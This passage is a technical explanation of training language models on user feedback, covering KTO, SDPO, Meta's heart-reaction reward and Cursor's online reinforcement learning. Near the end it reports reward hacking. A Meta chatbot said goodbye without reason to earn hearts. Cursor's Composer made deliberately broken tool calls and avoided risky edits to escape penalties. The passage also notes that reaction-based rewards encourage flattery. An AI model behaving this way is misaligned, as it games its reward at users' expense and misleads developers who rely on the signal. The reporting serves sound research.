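where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad answers. With λ_D = 1, the shop should choose a λ_U between 6 and 9. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on three of the researchers' datasets, whichever kind of rating was scarcer, and corresponds to a λ_U of 6.75. On a fourth dataset the best ratio was 1 to 1, or a λ_U of 9. If avoiding bad answers matters most, as it does for toxic language, they suggest going beyond this range, which here means a λ_U above 9.

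Later in training, a good answer might have r = 12 and a bad one r = −8, with z₀ = 2 and β = 0.1. The good answer is 10 above the reference point and the bad one is 10 below it, so both give σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73. The good answer's loss is 0.27, and the bad answer's loss is 1.82 because λ_U is 6.75. The larger weight makes better use of the 100 complaints but doesn't add information to them. A customer's accidental thumbs-down also counts 6.75 times.

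KTO limits the damage from such mistakes in another way. Each example's influence on the update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest at the reference point and shrinks on either side of it. For an answer marked good that the policy has moved strongly against, with β(r − z₀) = −3, the factor is 0.045, less than a fifth of its starting value of 0.25. For a pair that the policy misranks by the same margin, DPO's factor instead rises from 0.5 to 0.95. However, KTO may also ignore a correct rating that is hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more epochs if this happens.

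### KTO's results against DPO

Most published comparisons split existing preference pairs, marking the chosen answer as good and the rejected one as bad. KTO then uses the same texts as DPO, but without the information about which answers were paired. The first two rows of the table give win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against the training dataset's own answers. The other rows give benchmark scores for Zephyr, a model based on Mistral.

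| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 62.1% | 72.9% | – |
| GPT-4 as judge | 60.0% | 65.2% | 63.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| Questions in many languages (TydiQA) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

The human judges made 214 comparisons for each method, and the difference between KTO and DPO was statistically significant with them but not with GPT-4 as judge. The last column is the most relevant to ratings from real users, because it shows results from training on data with none of the original pairing left. KTO kept most of its advantage in that test, even though removing the pairing cut the Mistral model's training data by 72%.

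In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. Larger Llama models also did as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, whereas those trained with DPO alone gave rambling answers.

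Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when the preference data has little noise and few contradictions. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the reference model makes B twice as probable as A. At β = 1, the best policy under the DPO loss still favours B, by 57% to 43%, while KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A. KTO therefore helps the majority when the reference model is badly chosen, but users in the minority get the answer they prefer less often than under DPO.

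KTO has performed less well on feedback from logged conversations. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people test chatbots. They then used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Vicuna, which already followed instructions fairly well, hardly changed on MT-Bench, a test with short questions. On WildBench, which has longer requests from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat feedback and to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback. Mistral started far lower and improved considerably with WildChat feedback, but only slightly with LMSYS feedback.

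Unlike thumbs-up clicks, these labels were inferred by a classifier, which often got them wrong. Explicit ratings have problems too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give one to a useful clarifying question.

Developers still use KTO where a program can supply reliable marks. *Bathys* (2026), a report on AI agents that search the web, found that KTO training on good and bad search attempts was stronger and more stable than DPO on the same source material. An alternative, binary classifier optimisation, trains the policy's implicit reward to tell thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this loss needs no pairs and is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits how high the DPO loss can be.

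### Turning a complaint into a preference pair

A thumbs-down doesn't tell the model what to change, but a complaint often does. RLHI uses this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o classifies each follow-up message and picks out the new attempts that contain feedback.
2. The model revises its previous answer using the user's message. Its instructions are to keep the length similar unless the user asked otherwise, and not to mention the feedback.
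3. A reward model scores both versions, and the program drops the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original. Further filters remove pairs that probably come from unclear prompts, such as those with a very short original answer.
4. The model summarises the user's past messages in up to five points about how they like answers to be written. This summary is the user's persona.
5. DPO trains on the pair, with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the persona added to the prompt.

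The DPO loss is unchanged, except that every probability in it also depends on the persona. One set of weights can therefore serve people with opposite tastes. A pair from someone who wants statistics teaches the model mainly to add them when the persona indicates that preference, much as FSPO trains a model to use the choices in its prompt.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. They tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged the model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones, using a summary of each user's preferences. The table gives win rates over ChatGPT.

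| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with the persona in the prompt | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Ten people also judged 50 answers each, and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama model in 72.6% of comparisons.

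Without the complaint, the model answered the prompt again and the program kept only the good pairs. This version produced about 70% of the full gain (13.8 of 19.5 points), so the reward model seems to contribute much of the improvement. On AlpacaEval, which has no individual users, rewrites made with the complaint were hardly better than those made without it (35.2% against 34.7%).

The ablation on filtering supports the same conclusion. Guided rewrites raised the win rate on users' conversations by more than 20 points with the quality filters, but by only 2.5 points without them. On standard tests, the gain was more than 17 points with the filters and 3.3 without. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unclear prompts, harmful requests and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests.

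A few bad labels can greatly change what a reward model learns. Peng and colleagues trained one on 186,000 labels taken from WildChat replies, after correcting the labels for about 572 complaints about justified refusals. The model ranked a refusal above an unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But the corrections also made it more likely to rank a refusal above an answer to a harmless request, which lowered its accuracy on those prompts from 97.0% to 72.0%.

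Another ablation replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites alone, which did worse on both kinds of test.

Training on a few conversations from each of many users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. RLHI is therefore better suited to a company with many customers than to one person with a private model, although the persona still lets the model adapt to each customer.

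Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so each complaint was about an answer that no longer appeared in the conversation. If ChatGPT's answer was too long and Llama's was not, the complaint would lead to a pointless rewrite. A company training on its own model's conversations wouldn't have this problem, and might get more from the complaints.

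In a separate experiment, the complaints did match the answers. Simulated users read 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems and pointed out where the first mistake was in each, without correcting it. Training the model on its revisions raised its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### When a complaint asks for something new

Someone who asks for a poem and then writes "make it rhyme" may have wanted rhymes all along, or may have only just thought of them, in which case the original answer was not a mistake. Training the model to rhyme at the first request is right only if this user, or most users, would want that.

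Liu and colleagues tested how often this matters. They took LMSYS conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, either with the complaint included or from scratch. A reward model given both the request and the complaint scored the answers written with the complaint higher in 48% of cases. Given only the original request, it scored them higher in 19%. GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than the models the users had complained about, so it may have avoided many of their mistakes even without the complaint.

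They then used answers of both kinds for supervised fine-tuning. With WildChat data, use of the complaint raised Vicuna's score on the short MT-Bench questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. Mistral's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows these requests less closely.

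This conflicts with the improvement Jin and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. RLHI filters the rewrites, trains with DPO and gives the model a persona, which helps it distinguish lasting preferences from one-off requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also compares revisions made with and without the user's feedback, and reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title.

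### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, SDPO, relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. It works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer y to the conversation x, and the user replies with a message o.
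2. A program adds the user's reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model calculates the probability of each token of its old answer again, with this extra information. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of those that became less likely.

The signal for token i is the change in its log-probability:

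A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. In the paper's example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Signal |
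|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The comma gets the strongest penalty because the answer should have stopped there, while "YES" is correct and stays about as probable as before. A thumbs-down in KTO would have lowered the probability of the whole answer, including "YES".

For one answer, the training loss is −Σ A_i · log π(y_i | x, y_<i), with each A_i held fixed during the update. On average, this moves the policy in the direction that reduces the KL divergence between the model without the reply and the model with it. This is called "self-distillation" because the teacher and the student are the same model, with and without the reply.

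If the user's next message has nothing to do with the answer, the signal should be close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with examples such as a user who asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 × 4 is, and found signals near zero for almost every token. When the user instead asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative signals. SDPO therefore needs no classifier to separate feedback from new requests.

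### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. The conversations gave about 50,000 examples, each with a prompt, an answer and the user's reply. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including a version trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

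| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came without a reward model, human labels or new answers. Older ChatGPT models wrote the answers in these conversations, so Qwen3 learned from replies to another model's text. It might do better learning from replies to its own answers. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and code. Two versions of Olmo 3 improved only slightly.

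The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3 model directly on the old ChatGPT answers. Its AlpacaEval score halved, to 18.9, so SDPO's improvement didn't come from copying those answers. With SDPO, random conversations produced smaller gains than selected ones but did little harm, whereas RLHI lost most of its benefit without filtering. This is only a rough comparison, because the two methods had different starting models and tests.

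### Learning one user's taste through conversation

SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. In one experiment, a simulated user wanted summaries that were concise, casual and suitable for beginners, and wrote a brief reaction to each one. After 50 interactions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won over 95%. That was at least as good as putting a full description of the user's taste in the original model's prompt. The model was updated once every 16 interactions, so the first 50 amount to only about three updates.

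The model also adapted soon after the simulated user's taste switched to the opposite at 250 interactions. In a longer run of 1,500 interactions, an 8-billion-parameter model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

Learning from real users would probably take longer, because the simulated user reacted to every answer and commented only on the style preferences in its profile. If a quarter of someone's messages contain feedback, as Jin and colleagues' count suggests, 50 useful reactions would take around 190 messages, and many of those reactions would concern facts or missing details. In the summary experiment, the same model played the user and judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual correctness, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the summaries were still accurate.

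SDPO's loss also has no frozen reference model, so nothing in it limits how far the policy drifts over months of use. In DITTO, updating the reference model in every round led to much worse results. The model's style did not collapse in the 1,500-interaction run, but a developer would still want to test its other abilities regularly.

### How much a rating, a choice and a sentence convey

Information theory measures a message in bits by how much uncertainty it removes. A choice between two evenly matched answers conveys one bit. If 90% of ratings are thumbs-up, a thumbs-up conveys only 0.15 bits because it was expected, while a thumbs-down conveys 3.3 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per rating, about half as much as the choice between two answers. A sentence that picks out one of 1,000 equally likely complaints conveys about 10 bits.

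Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give an example of the information lost when written feedback is reduced to a score. One critic calls an answer redundant but correct, and another calls a different answer compact but full of typos. Both answers might get a score of 0.8, although they need different corrections.

Their own method puts the criticism in front of the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the answer that received it. The model learns which kinds of answer receive which kinds of comment, so after training a user can ask for an answer that would receive praise. The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using scores from the same critic. The richer feedback made little difference in mathematics, where correctness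 matters most. It might help more with writing, but this experiment didn't test that.

The wording of the feedback also affected accuracy. In a smaller version of the experiment, the model reached 35.3% accuracy with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with casual comments like those of ordinary users. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds. Comments about length caused a problem, because repeated praise for being concise taught the model to write shorter and shorter answers.

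How much a model can learn from written feedback depends on how well it can interpret it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies an idea similar to SDPO to AI agents. Its teacher is given what happened right after each step, the final outcome and a written diagnosis of the step. Results were 4.5 points lower when the teacher was given only what happened right after each step. An ordinary user's reply may likewise show that something went wrong without explaining what.

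Each method also depends on different assumptions about the user:

| Method | What the user provides | What has to be true of the user |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A choice between two answers | They read both answers and usually pick the one that suits them better |
| KTO | A rating of one answer | They apply a similar standard each time, and rate bad answers as well as good ones |
| RLHI | A complaint or correction | They would have wanted the revised answer from the start, and their past messages reveal their lasting tastes |
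| SDPO | Any reply | Their reply reflects how good the answer was, and the model understands it correctly |

In their mathematical analysis of SDPO, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that users are more likely to send replies that have a higher reward for them, and that the model updates its probabilities as an ideal statistician would. Under these assumptions, which they call idealised, the average signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. In practice, people also write "thanks" out of politeness or complain about correct answers.

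The assumption about lasting tastes is the hardest to check from a conversation, because a complaint rarely shows where else it applies. In RLHI, the persona can record where a complaint applies if earlier messages show it, while SDPO can learn this only from further replies.

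## Reinforcement fine-tuning on user feedback

DPO and KTO train only on answers that someone has judged. Reinforcement fine-tuning on user feedback usually fits a reward model to users' judgements first, then uses it to score new answers that no user has seen. A small set of labels can therefore guide training on many more answers, but any mistakes in the reward model also affect training on those answers.

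### The training loop

The loop has five steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the feedback. For preference pairs, the usual loss is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). This is the DPO loss with a separate network's reward in place of the policy's implicit one. For single ratings, the network learns to predict the probability of a good rating.
2. Take a batch of prompts and sample several answers to each from the current policy.
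3. Score the answers with the reward model.
4. Change the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customer choices between pairs of replies, and 10,000 customer questions with no feedback. Sampling four replies to each of these questions gives 40,000 replies to train on, with scores that are all based on the same 1,000 choices. DPO would train only on the 2,000 replies that customers chose between.

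The extra scores help because, as in online DPO, they apply to the policy's current answers, but they add no information about the customers. If the preferred replies happened to contain more exclamation marks, the reward model may reward exclamation marks in all 40,000 new replies. Its scores also become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like the replies the reward model was trained on. Developers can correct this by collecting new labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Asghari and colleagues did the same, and also selected which answers to ask about.

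### A simple policy-gradient update

Step 4 needs a rule for turning scores into weight changes. For a given prompt, the policy's average reward is J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

This is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it from a sample. The reward enters only as a number, which means it can come from a reward model, a click or a person's score. A simple version samples K answers and changes the weights θ by

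Δθ = α · (1/K) · Σ A_k · ∇ log π(y_k|x), where A_k = r_k − r̄.

Here α is the learning rate, r̄ is the average reward of the K answers, and A_k is the advantage of answer k. The update raises the probability of answers that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

In the earlier parcel example, the reference model gave the blunt reply a probability of 60%, the friendly one 30% and the evasive one 10%. Suppose four samples produce three blunt replies, each with a reward of 0, and one friendly reply with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each blunt reply has an advantage of −0.25 and the friendly one +0.75. If the policy has one adjustable number per reply and α = 1, a single update changes the probabilities to 52% for the blunt reply, 38% for the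 friendly one and 10% for the evasive one.

If all four replies have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens about 25% of the time in this example, and would happen about 96% of the time if the friendly reply had a probability of only 1%. Like DPO, reinforcement learning works best on behaviour the model already shows fairly often.

The program can keep the policy near its starting point by replacing each reward r with r − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. At β = 1, the best policy gives the friendly reply a probability of 54%. Its adjusted reward is then 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, and the other two replies also have 0.42 because their probabilities have fallen. All the advantages are therefore zero, and training stops changing the policy. DPO's derivation starts from this same solution, which the program reaches here by repeated sampling.

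Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and limits how much one update can change the probabilities. Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It penalises all of an otherwise polite 200-token reply for one rude phrase, whereas SDPO can single out the phrase.

### Heart reactions at Meta

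*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, and called the method RLUF. Users can react to any of the chatbot's messages with a heart, called a love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of them.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were the reaction most strongly associated with users coming back. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, since users who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more often.

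The reward model, P[Love], learned to predict whether a message would get a heart. Its training set had a million examples, and the researchers raised the share with a heart to 10%. The rest counted as negative, although a missing heart usually means only that the user didn't react. In tests on later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85. Given a random message with a heart and a random one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time.

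P[Love] also predicted the popularity of whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how reliable the scores remain once a policy is optimised for them. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

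Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The program sampled four answers to each prompt and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty, instead of weighting every answer by its advantage. If each of the roughly 10,000 updates used 128 prompts, the reward models scored about five million new answers in a run.

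Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
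| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is much larger than chance would explain. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent when many came from the same users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

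The last version received 280 more hearts per million prompts than the first but was noticeably less helpful. Its Bradley–Terry score was 0.25 lower, which means people would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores have a clear meaning.

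The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" One user who typed gibberish got a farewell after every message. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so it rewarded the policy for saying goodbye even when the conversation wasn't over. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

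The farewells probably earned few of the extra hearts. At the highest weight, about 21,000 more answers per million contained "bye". If each had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of 0.1%, the farewells would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Other changes, such as the warmer tone, must have produced most of the increase. A warmer tone is harder to recognise as a fault than a misplaced goodbye. Rewarding reactions can also encourage flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

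Meta relied less on such signals in the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the developers trained models to predict five user signals, including love reactions, but kept only thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two signals to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from annotators' choices because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

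The reward model trained on annotators' choices could still be misleading. It scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The developers now treat a reward-model win rate above 65%, or a large difference between the two sources, as a warning of over-optimisation. One failed version is weak evidence for that exact threshold, but the comparison requires no new labels.

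### How much traffic a rare reaction needs

At a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A company with 1,000 customers who each send 20 messages a day would get about 20 hearts a day, so collecting 100,000 would take nearly 14 years. One person sending 20 messages a day would give a heart about once every 50 days.

Testing the result also requires many user prompts. The same company would need 150 days to test three versions on a million prompts each, and a million prompts were barely enough for Meta to detect a 9.7% increase. A small company would do better to ask some customers to compare answers, even if few agree to do so.

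Comparisons also make better use of a small dataset. Han and colleagues trained two reward models on a public set of preference pairs, one on the complete pairs and the other on only one answer from each pair, marked good or bad. The second model was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences. The difference was larger with fewer examples and became marginal only above 100,000.

### Cursor's updates during the day

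Some products get feedback on almost everything the model does. Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained the model behind it in September 2025, when it handled over 400 million requests a day. (Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the editor is now called Grok Build.)

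The aim was to show a suggestion only if the user would probably want it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. Different rewards would set a different threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether the model could go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

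This version of the loop uses the user's response as the reward, so it has no reward model. That removes one source of error, but each response applies to only one suggestion. The policy-gradient formula also requires answers from the current policy, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could calculate the next update. A round took 1.5 to 2 hours, or around 25 to 33 million requests at 400 million a day, though many would not have led to a visible suggestion.

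The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Training mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

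By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an AI agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. In live tests with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains were modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

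Composer also found two flaws in the reward:

- The program originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. With a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded one has no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
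- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect, because they complain when the work isn't done. In their second example, though, the company's own monitoring revealed the problem. A user who gets one extra clarifying question may not see anything wrong.

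A single reward for a long task also does little to show which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added short written hints where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model is then trained to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint, for that turn only. This is close to SDPO, except that the developer supplies the hint and the ordinary reward for the whole task still applies.

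### Reusing one user's verdict

Without Cursor's traffic, a developer can get more from each verdict by having the model try the same task again. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, did this with AI agents that work on files:

1. The agent completes a task once, and a simulated user returns a score and a written comment.
2. A program restores a saved copy of the original files, and the agent makes seven more attempts that the user never sees.
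3. A frozen copy of the original model uses the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback to write a marking scheme.
4. The same frozen model scores each extra attempt three times against this scheme, and the program keeps the median.
5. A GRPO-style update trains the agent on the seven extra attempts.

The model's scores tended to be too high, but a bias that affects all seven attempts equally doesn't change the advantages. If every score is 0.2 too high, so is the average. The user's score for the first attempt lacks this bias, so Tan and colleagues left that attempt out of the group.

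Scoring errors that differ between attempts don't cancel when the attempts are compared. If each error is at most ε, the attempt with the highest score can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε. This can happen when the best attempt is scored ε too low and a worse one ε too high. Extra attempts are therefore sure to help when the best of them is expected to beat a single attempt by more than 2ε.

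On new AI research tasks, the method with extra attempts raised a small Gemma 4 model's average score from 21.3 to 41.2. Reinforcement learning on the first attempts alone reached 37.0 after 1,800 pieces of feedback, and the method with extra attempts nearly matched that score within the first 500. Its lead was smaller on office tasks (46.8 against 44.5).

It is less clear how much of this came from the user's feedback. In short runs of 20 updates, even when the feedback was misleading 80% of the time, the method did better than with a marking scheme based on the task description alone. Tan and colleagues point out that the scheme built from feedback also draws on the agent's first attempt, which may help even when the feedback is wrong. The method needs less feedback but more computing, since the agent does every task eight times.

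### Written critiques from a scarce expert

For some tasks, only a few specialists can give useful feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to train a model when an expert can review only a small share of its answers. Ye and Benton used the expert's written critiques to build a proxy reward model, a weaker model that stands in for the expert during training.

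No human experts took part. A stronger model played the expert in both settings:

- Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

In each case, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured the share each cheaper method recovered.

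One group of methods left the proxy's weights unchanged and put guidance in its prompt. The most developed version worked as follows:

1. The expert model turns ten graded examples into a rubric, a detailed marking scheme. This happens 20 times for stories and ten times for plans, and the program keeps the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's.
2. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 updates.
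3. The expert grades about 100 new answers. If its scores have not dropped significantly, training continues.
4. If they have dropped, the policy has begun to over-optimise. Training stops, the expert critiques fresh answers, and the process returns to step 1 with new rubrics.

Other methods fine-tuned the proxy to imitate the expert's critiques and scores. These proxies were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton collected fresh critiques at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 updates instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation. They then trained the proxy on these critiques. The table shows what share of the maximum gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert reviews it used than direct training.

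| Proxy reward model | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where a proxy given only the expert's instructions did at least as well. The rubric method used most of the expert's reviews to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Fine-tuning the proxy was much more effective, but it needed thousands of critiques at the start. With too few, fine-tuning reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert.

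Ye and Benton also restarted the story-writing policy from the beginning with proxies from different stages. Proxies that had learned from critiques of later answers recovered the whole gain, while the one trained only on the original model's answers did not. The story-writing runs had no KL penalty, so they depended heavily on the proxy staying accurate as the policy changed.

Training a proxy to predict only the expert's score worked less well. Ye and Benton tested this with as much data as in the largest story-writing run. The policy over-optimised within 200 updates after every refresh, whereas the proxy trained on full critiques supported rounds of 800. Some of the difference may come from the lack of reasoning rather than the lack of critiques, because the score-only proxy also gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

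In the reverse experiment, a proxy that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that had both, and recovered about 80% of the gain. An expert may therefore be able to skip the scores and explain what is good and bad about an answer.

Agreement between the proxy and the expert doesn't guarantee that the expert's scores will rise. Ye and Benton measured the correlation between the two sets of advantages, and in some later rounds the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation accurately also took about 1,000 expert reviews.

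Even with these savings, the methods need a lot of feedback. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert reviews for stories, 50 times fewer than direct training, which implies about 150,000 for direct training. Recovering the full gain with a third as many reviews would still take about 50,000. Even the smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each, not counting any fresh critiques. Human experts may also disagree with each other more than one model disagrees with itself. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

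## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones to ask for

More comparisons usually produce a better model, but each one tends to add less than the one before. Selecting the best pairs from a labelled dataset reduces the computing needed but not the human effort, because people have already labelled the pairs. To save human effort, a developer has to choose carefully which answers to ask people about, or let the model label some of its own answers. Reported savings range from none to more than tenfold.

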